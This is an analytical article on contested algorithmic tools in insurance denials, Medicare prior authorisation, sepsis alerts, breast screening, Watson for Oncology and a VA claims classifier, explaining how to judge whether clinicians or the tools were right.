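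Independent reviewers sometimes upheld the insurers' denials. Glennette Kell had emergency surgery in August 2023 that left her leg immobilised by a metal frame. When UnitedHealth stopped paying after about two weeks in a nursing facility, she appealed to an outside organisation that reviews such decisions for Medicare, and won. The day before she won, UnitedHealth had sent her another denial. She appealed that one too and lost, although she says she still couldn't walk. Carol Clemens lost her appeal in December 2023 when, according to the complaint, she could speak only a few words and couldn't walk without help. She fell three days after going home and soon went to hospital with a severe brain bleed.

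A fall so soon after discharge suggests that Clemens may have left too early. But frail people also fall after stays of the right length, so one fall doesn't prove this. A better test would compare fall rates between patients whose coverage ended on the predicted date and similar patients who stayed as long as their doctors advised.

### What the courts have decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, allowed part of the case to continue, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), he dismissed several of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides many of the state laws that would otherwise apply to these plans, but he kept the claims about breaches of the plans' own terms.

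*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that, under the plan documents, clinicians would make coverage decisions. A trial may therefore depend mainly on who made the decisions and only partly on whether they were medically correct. UnitedHealth could lose even if every patient was ready to go home, and it could win if its physicians made their own judgments, even if many of those were mistaken.

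On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including everything analysing or discussing nH Predict. Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the company also had to produce performance and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether it rewarded staff for following the predictions. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it began using the tool, but the judge included records back to January 2017, which should allow a comparison with practice before the tool.

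The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code. They may not need it to test the predictions, since anyone with each patient's predicted discharge date and medical records could check whether the patient was ready to leave by then.

The court has since extended several deadlines. In August 2026 the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). The defence was based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. By then the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members, and no court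 had ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promises or nH Predict gave wrong predictions.

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar proposed class action over its own use of naviHealth. The suit was still pending in October 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

The lawsuit against Cigna concerns PxDx, a tool that checks whether a procedure fits the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the doctors could hardly have considered each patient, but a fast denial can still be correct if the plan doesn't cover the procedure. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto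 Denials Suit*).

### The 90% and 0.2% figures

The "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth case is a reversal rate. The plaintiffs allege that internal appeals or federal administrative judges reverse more than 90% of denials, and they infer that nH Predict is wrong that often. They allege this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but haven't yet proved it. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

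The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of insurance sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whose customers are mostly younger than people on Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused prior authorisation requests in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

Even if both figures were right, they would barely narrow down the number of wrong denials. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and reviewers reverse 180. If the reviewers are always right, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were correct. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980.

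More appeals narrow the range only slightly. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers refused admissions to nursing facilities in June 2024. Across 19 insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The table applies both sets of rates to 100,000 denials.

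| | Rates in the lawsuit | Nursing facility rates, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 18,000 |
| Reversals | 180 | 17,100 |
| Fewest possible wrong denials | 180 | 17,100 |
| Most possible wrong denials | 99,980 | 99,100 |

The official figures are more worrying for insurers than those in the lawsuit, because they suggest that at least 17% of refusals were wrong, assuming that each reversal on appeal corrected a mistake. The insurers decided these appeals themselves. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the appealed refusals it handled, according to Healthcare Dive. Nearly all of those refusals may have been mistakes, or the company may approve almost anyone who appeals because contesting the appeal isn't worth the cost. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says many refusals result from paperwork errors, such as incorrect information from doctors. In those cases an insurer could reasonably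 refuse a request and then approve it once the doctor corrects the form.

Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. This range may partly reflect how willing each insurer is to reverse its own decisions.

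Medicare Advantage insurers also had high reversal rates before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. Between 2014 and 2016, they reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018). That figure covers many kinds of care, and unpaid bills as well as refused requests, so it can't show whether the tool made decisions worse.

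### A sample that would settle it

To estimate how many denials are wrong, researchers would need a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Independent doctors would read each patient's records and apply Medicare's coverage rules, without seeing the prediction or the outcome of any appeal. The researchers would also need to include some approved cases so that the doctors couldn't assume the insurer had denied every one.

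A few hundred cases would be enough to estimate the error rate. If the doctors found 120 wrong denials in a random sample of 400, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The insurer in the example would have issued roughly 25,500 to 34,500 wrong denials out of 100,000, a far narrower range than appeals can provide. In the UnitedHealth case, the March order requires the company to identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. If the lawyers chose those members at random and independent doctors could read their files, the margin of error would be no more than 6 points.

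In a 2022 report, the inspector general similarly reviewed a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict and covers many kinds of care, so it can't be used to estimate the tool's error rate. But it suggests that the share of all denials that are wrong can be far lower than the share of appeals that succeed.

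Even a perfect estimate of wrong denials wouldn't give nH Predict's error rate, because physicians may have refused care that the tool's prediction supported or approved care beyond the predicted date. To test the tool, the independent doctors would also have to judge when each patient was ready to leave, and researchers would have to compare those dates with the predictions.

### What happened to denial rates

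In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report based on internal documents from Humana, CVS and UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to an account of the report that Hoerner (2025) submitted to North Dakota's legislature. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold over the same period.

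If the requests were similar in both years, UnitedHealthcare refused 14 more of every 100 patients in 2022 than it would have in 2019. The refusal rate rose as the company began using nH Predict and bought naviHealth, but the pandemic also began during those years, and UnitedHealthcare may have changed its criteria for other reasons. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the additional refusals were wrong, since the company may have approved too many requests before.

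The subcommittee's findings about staff are more directly relevant to nH Predict. According to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), the insurers insisted that humans made all final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways employees may have felt pressure to follow a machine's recommendation.

According to the inspector general's figures, naviHealth refused 14% of the nursing facility requests it handled in June 2024, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. These differences are much smaller than UnitedHealthcare's ninefold increase, and naviHealth's patients may have had different needs. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal, only slightly above the 95% for all companies. The inspector general's staff acknowledged that they couldn't tell from their data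 which refusals were inappropriate.

Waiting for an appeal may harm even the patients who win. The average appeal took six days, and 17% took ten days or more, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, published by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. Most of these patients wait in hospital, where a longer stay increases the risk of infection and delays rehabilitation.

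None of these figures cover stays that an insurer approved and then cut short, as in Lokken's case. The two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked UnitedHealthcare to report by 28 July 2026 how many cut-off notices it had issued since 2023, how many patients had appealed and how many had won. They also asked how often patients who won received another notice, as Kell alleges she did. The answers would describe appeals over cut-offs much better than the lawsuit's figures do, but they wouldn't show how many of the unappealed notices were wrong.

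### WISeR: the government's own experiment

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required any. The six-year pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulation implants and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency care and treatment that a patient can't safely wait for.

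CMS had reason to suspect waste. Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* in the Financial Express. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services included in WISeR.

CMS hired a technology company for each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software helps check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, but only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment. CMS plans to exempt some doctors whose requests the companies nearly always approve.

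The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they reject care. CMS also said it would penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they'll lose* (2026). But if most patients and doctors don't challenge wrong refusals, a company can refuse necessary care, keep its share of the savings and still have a low appeal rate.

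Doctors soon complained about delays and errors. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, although CMS had planned for 72 hours. Arizona physicians reported spending more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waiting weeks for it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. An Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received spinal injections for years spent ten hours on the road for one injection because of the new approval process, as CBS News reported in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

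These complaints are mostly about slow administration and provide little evidence of whether the software judges medical need correctly. Critics also worry about automation bias, where busy clinicians simply accept the software's assessment. The company in Texas, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. Officials estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Both could be true if the software approves simple requests and clinicians refuse or return the rest, but nobody has published how often those clinicians disagree with the software.

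Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the pilot, answered that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". CMS has since acknowledged some of the delays. It ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end WISeR by 31 December 2026.

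The first independent results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country, so that a nationwide fall in treatment wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of WISeR. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other affected services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval. This makes it more likely that the approval process caused the fall.

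Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. In some cases, a doctor or patient may have decided that asking for approval wasn't worth the trouble, so no reviewer ever saw a request. Those patients wouldn't appear in records of denials and appeals. To find out whether they needed the treatment, researchers would have to follow similar patients in the pilot states and elsewhere and compare their pain, mobility and later hospital visits.

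## Patient outcomes: hospital tools that clinicians disputed

When a nurse disputes a hospital alarm for a disease, a test can sometimes show within a day or so whether the alarm was right. Researchers can also compare thousands of alarms with the patients' later records. They have studied sepsis alarms most closely. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but staff often can't be sure at that stage whether a patient has sepsis.

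### The alarm and the nurses

Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version is a regression equation that uses facts about a patient to calculate a score from 0 to 100. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication among the facts the model uses. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

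Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. Although drawing the patient's blood could expose him to infection and add to his costs, she did so, and the test was negative.

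Beebe believed she wasn't free to refuse, but UC Davis said that it recommends blood tests after an alert and doesn't require them. It also said that it disciplines nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care".

Beebe was right about her patient, but one negative test doesn't show that the hospital was wrong to want it. Any screening alarm sends some people without the disease for tests. The policy is reasonable if the alarm finds enough cases that staff would otherwise have missed. Beebe also doubted that it did, saying in *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis alert ever going off.

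An alert can also be right about the disease while the treatment that follows is wrong for the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when his hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor then ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

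The catheter was what Meehl called a "broken leg", a fact that a formula doesn't account for and that justifies overriding it. Hart's objection would have been sound whether or not the woman had sepsis. Because he prevailed, we don't know how the fluids would have affected her.

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 nurses and found that 24% had received prompts from AI to make choices they believed were against a patient's interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% said they needed permission. These figures reflect the nurses' understanding of their hospitals' rules and don't measure how often the nurses were right.

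Another dispute at UC Davis concerned the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital gave it to patients in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe had asked for a formal discussion before the launch. Managers told nurses that the sensor could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but she argued that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This supports the nurses' doubts about the sensor's usefulness, though it doesn't show that every alert they disputed was false.

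### What the Michigan test found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. The table shows the results, with the remaining cells calculated from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
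|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning that 12% of alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert gave little reassurance, since 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

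Hospitals can change sensitivity by moving the threshold for an alert, so researchers also measure how well a model ranks patients. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

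A nurse at Michigan who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time but would also have dismissed 843 real cases, so ignoring alerts can be unsafe even when most are false. The alarm might have speeded up treatment for only 183 of those 843 patients, because the rest had received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

The tool also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals.

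### A model that borrowed the doctors' suspicion

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis or recognise it late. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

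The model's inputs caused a related problem. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the patient's record and can raise the next score. The alert may then be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the university, suspected the model relied partly on such signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

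Researchers can test whether a model identifies sepsis risk before clinicians do by discarding scores from after the clinicians' first response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the results of one such study. The model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

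This affects how much weight an alert deserves in a disagreement. When an alert matches a doctor's suspicion because the model used her own orders as input, it isn't an independent second opinion. When she suspects nothing, the record contains fewer of the clues the model relied on, so the model was weakest in the cases where an alert could have helped most.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that didn't exist when it developed the first version. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

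*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

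The next table compares the Michigan test of the first version with three tests of the second. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained model that ran silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, so its scores couldn't influence treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports the same kind of test at three other hospitals in the Boston area, using a model with no local training.

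| Test | Version | AUROC | Cases caught | Patients checked per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 8 |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 4–8 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 9 |
| Three Boston-area hospitals | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 7 |

The second version therefore catches many more cases for a similar number of patients checked, although the tests used different definitions of sepsis. Nurses who say that most sepsis alerts are false are right about both versions, but this is a weaker reason to abandon the second than the first.

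The sensitivity figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed cases lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

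Nurses respond to alerts one at a time, and the usual statistics may not show how many they get. Tuttle and colleagues first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This produced the AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

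Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to interrupt staff less. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC of a fairly accurate model dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. A false alarm early in a patient's stay could silence a useful one a few hours later.

Whether an alert counts as true or false also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on hospital quality reporting. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, which creates another form of the selective labels problem. If a model flagged a patient whom nobody treated, the study would record a false alarm even if she had sepsis.

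### Whether patients lived longer

None of these tests measured whether alerts saved lives. Even a model with modest accuracy might save some by making staff act sooner, but if staff ignore the alerts, the model might save nobody, however accurate it is. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

A randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found evidence in favour of the Epic alarm. In the emergency department, some patients' care teams could see the sepsis warning and others couldn't. Patients whose teams saw it received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital on average. The hospital announced the result itself, but the study was peer reviewed, and its design is stronger than a comparison of hospitals with and without the alarm. The result suggests that a tool with many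 false alerts can still help when staff have a good way of responding, though it doesn't show that a nurse would be wrong to doubt a particular alert.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alarms in emergency care, only three of which looked at outcomes in practice. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

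The best-known result on deaths comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a statistical model, like Epic's, that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and doctors. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS covering 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

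*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3% in that group, compared with 17.6% in the other. If prompt responses caused the whole difference, they would prevent about one death for every 30 patients with sepsis.

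But the researchers didn't decide at random which alerts clinicians would answer quickly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may answer alerts late and also give worse care in other ways. Suppose that a quick response has no effect at all, and that two wards each have 1,000 patients with sepsis:

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Deaths | Not confirmed within 3 hours | Deaths |
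|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward (10% die) | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Overwhelmed ward (20% die) | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Both wards | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Mortality looks a third lower after a quick response, even though the response changed nothing. Comparing patients within each ward would remove this apparent benefit. The TREWS researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could, but they couldn't adjust for anything missing from the records. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest.

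The study also can't show whether clinicians were generally right to dismiss TREWS alerts. Everyone in the comparison had sepsis, so a clinician who dismissed one of these 6,877 alerts because she thought the patient didn't have it was mistaken. The study didn't count the false alarms that clinicians correctly dismissed. A trial that showed alerts to randomly chosen teams and counted deaths, unnecessary antibiotics and the time staff spent on false alarms would answer both questions.

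### Breast screening: the AI flags a scan and the readers clear it

Breast screening is a fairer test of disagreements because programmes can follow women whom radiologists have cleared. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A cancer diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is called an interval cancer. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew later.

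The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. The AI, a statistical model trained on mammograms, scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on high-risk scans. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, so the AI couldn't overrule them.

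Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. False alarms occurred in 1.5% and 1.4% of women, respectively, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
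| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. The results support replacing the second reader for most scans, but the trial hasn't shown that doing so reduces deaths. It also compared two ways of organising the work, so it can't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed about a scan.

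In a Norwegian study published in *Radiology* in 2022, Larsen and colleagues ran an AI system on 122,969 earlier screening examinations that radiologists had read without it. The system gave its highest score to roughly a tenth of the examinations. That group contained 653 of the 752 cancers that the radiologists had found and 92 of the 205 interval cancers.

In those 92 cases, the radiologists cleared a woman whom the AI would have flagged and who was later diagnosed with cancer. But the AI also gave its top score to more than 11,000 examinations that were not followed by a cancer diagnosis before the next screening. Among women with a top score and no cancer found at screening, fewer than one in a hundred developed an interval cancer, though that was still about eight times the rate among women with lower scores.

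A radiologist who clears a flagged woman is therefore nearly always right, but the flag is still informative. Recalling everyone with a top score would bring back thousands of healthy women to find at most 92 more cancers, some of which may not have been visible yet. A second look at the flagged scans would be much less of a burden, provided that the radiologists judge them carefully. In laboratory studies, incorrect AI advice has misled even experienced readers.

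### Watson for Oncology and the measure of agreement

IBM's Watson for Oncology used a cancer patient's details to sort possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", which is a harder task than finding a disease. It predated today's language models, and cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained it. Hospitals in India, Thailand, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere adopted it during the 2010s. Their doctors could reject its advice, so the dispute was over the institutions' decision to buy and promote the system.

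In July 2018, STAT published internal IBM documents in which specialists and customers described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the problem was that the system had been trained on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from testing, not from a real patient's care. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that his hospital couldn't use the product for most cases.

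These objections are good evidence that some recommendations were wrong, because a drug's known dangers don't depend on how the patient fares. The objections don't show how common such mistakes were, or that any patient received a harmful treatment as a result.

Supporters could cite studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors. At Manipal, a hospital group in India, its options matched the tumour board's choice in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A case counted as a match if Watson listed the board's choice as recommended or for consideration, even if it didn't rank that choice first. In a Chinese study, agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer, which Chinese and American doctors often treat differently.

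Both figures measure how often the system agreed with doctors, not how often it was right. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, a tumour board chooses it for 80 of them, and the system makes the same choice as the board for 93. If the board was right in all 7 disagreements, the system was right for 73 patients. If the system was right in all 7, it was right for 87. In both cases, the board and the system also agreed on the wrong treatment for some patients. Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The 12% for stomach cancer may reflect differences between Chinese and New York practice more than errors by either side.

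To find out which advice was better, researchers would have had to randomly assign patients to care with or without the system and compare their survival and side effects. IBM eventually discontinued Watson for Oncology and in 2022 sold much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

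## Re-tests: employees and outside scientists who checked the tool's results

Some experts who doubt a tool have the data and skill to test it themselves. In March 2021 a data scientist on a fellowship at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told his supervisor that an AI tool for disability claims wasn't saving the time the VA said it saved. He based this on the VA's own records. The VA put the same tool back into use. In July it withdrew the tool and removed him from his job.

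### A classifier for veterans' claims

Veterans submit more than 1.5 million claims a year for disability compensation and pensions. Before staff gather evidence for a claim, somebody has to enter it in the claims system and translate the veteran's words into official categories. The Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface (CAAPI), a statistical model rather than a language model, did this automatically. The federal Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, whose fellows helped build CAAPI, gives an example on its page *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster*. When a veteran writes "ringing in my ears", the software chooses "hearing loss", and the veteran can then get an appointment with an audiologist.

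The same page, which apparently uses an earlier name for the tool, presents it as a success. The share of claims entering the system without manual work rose from 6.9% in June 2019 to 40.5% a year later. The classifier had processed more than 400,000 claims and saved $1.5 million in labour, or about $3.75 per claim. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the VA also expected the tool to shorten the wait for a decision by three to five days.

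The fellow, who had joined in October 2020 to help reduce waiting times, checked whether the tool shortened the wait, which it could fail to do even if it saved labour. According to Santiago, who quotes the later court opinion, he found that the tool "was giving wrong predictions" and that the gains claimed for it "were not tethered to the truth". He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool had slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks when the submission was complicated.

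### How a faster start led to a later decision

*Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap*, an analysis that a VA fellow published on a government website in June 2021, also reports the five-day delay. The fellow is probably the same man, although press accounts date his blog post to April. The analysis compares claims the classifier entered with claims staff entered by hand, using records from January 2020 to January 2021.

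| Average per claim | Entered by the classifier | Entered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the claim was in the system | 3.59 | 3.77 |
| Medical conditions claimed | 9 | 11 |
| Days until the last change to the list of conditions | 62 | 55 |
| Locations that handled the claim | 3 | 2 |
| Days from receipt to closure | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The classifier saved about four hours at the start, but the claims it processed took longer at later stages. Staff made their last changes to the list of conditions a week later than they did for claims entered by hand, and the claims passed through more offices. The analysis attributes the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies" without identifying them.

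The fellow measured how many of the conditions entered for a claim survived later corrections, and the average was 84% for both the classifier and staff. The classifier did slightly better on special issues, which are labels such as exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange. These figures don't confirm that wrong categories are why the classifier's claims took longer. The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence that the classifier made more mistakes than staff did.

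The analysis also explains why the promised saving of three to five days was unrealistic. In the fellow's model of manual claims, entering a claim one day sooner brought the decision forward by 0.7 days. Entering every claim instantly would therefore save only about 2.6 days (0.7 × 3.8). To save more, the classifier would also have had to reduce the work staff did afterwards.

No claims processor could have noticed the delay from individual cases, because processing times had a standard deviation of 72 days and a claim that takes 88 days looks much like one that takes 83. Across 716,000 claims, however, chance would explain a difference of only about a third of a day, assuming half went through each method and times varied as much as in the published analysis.

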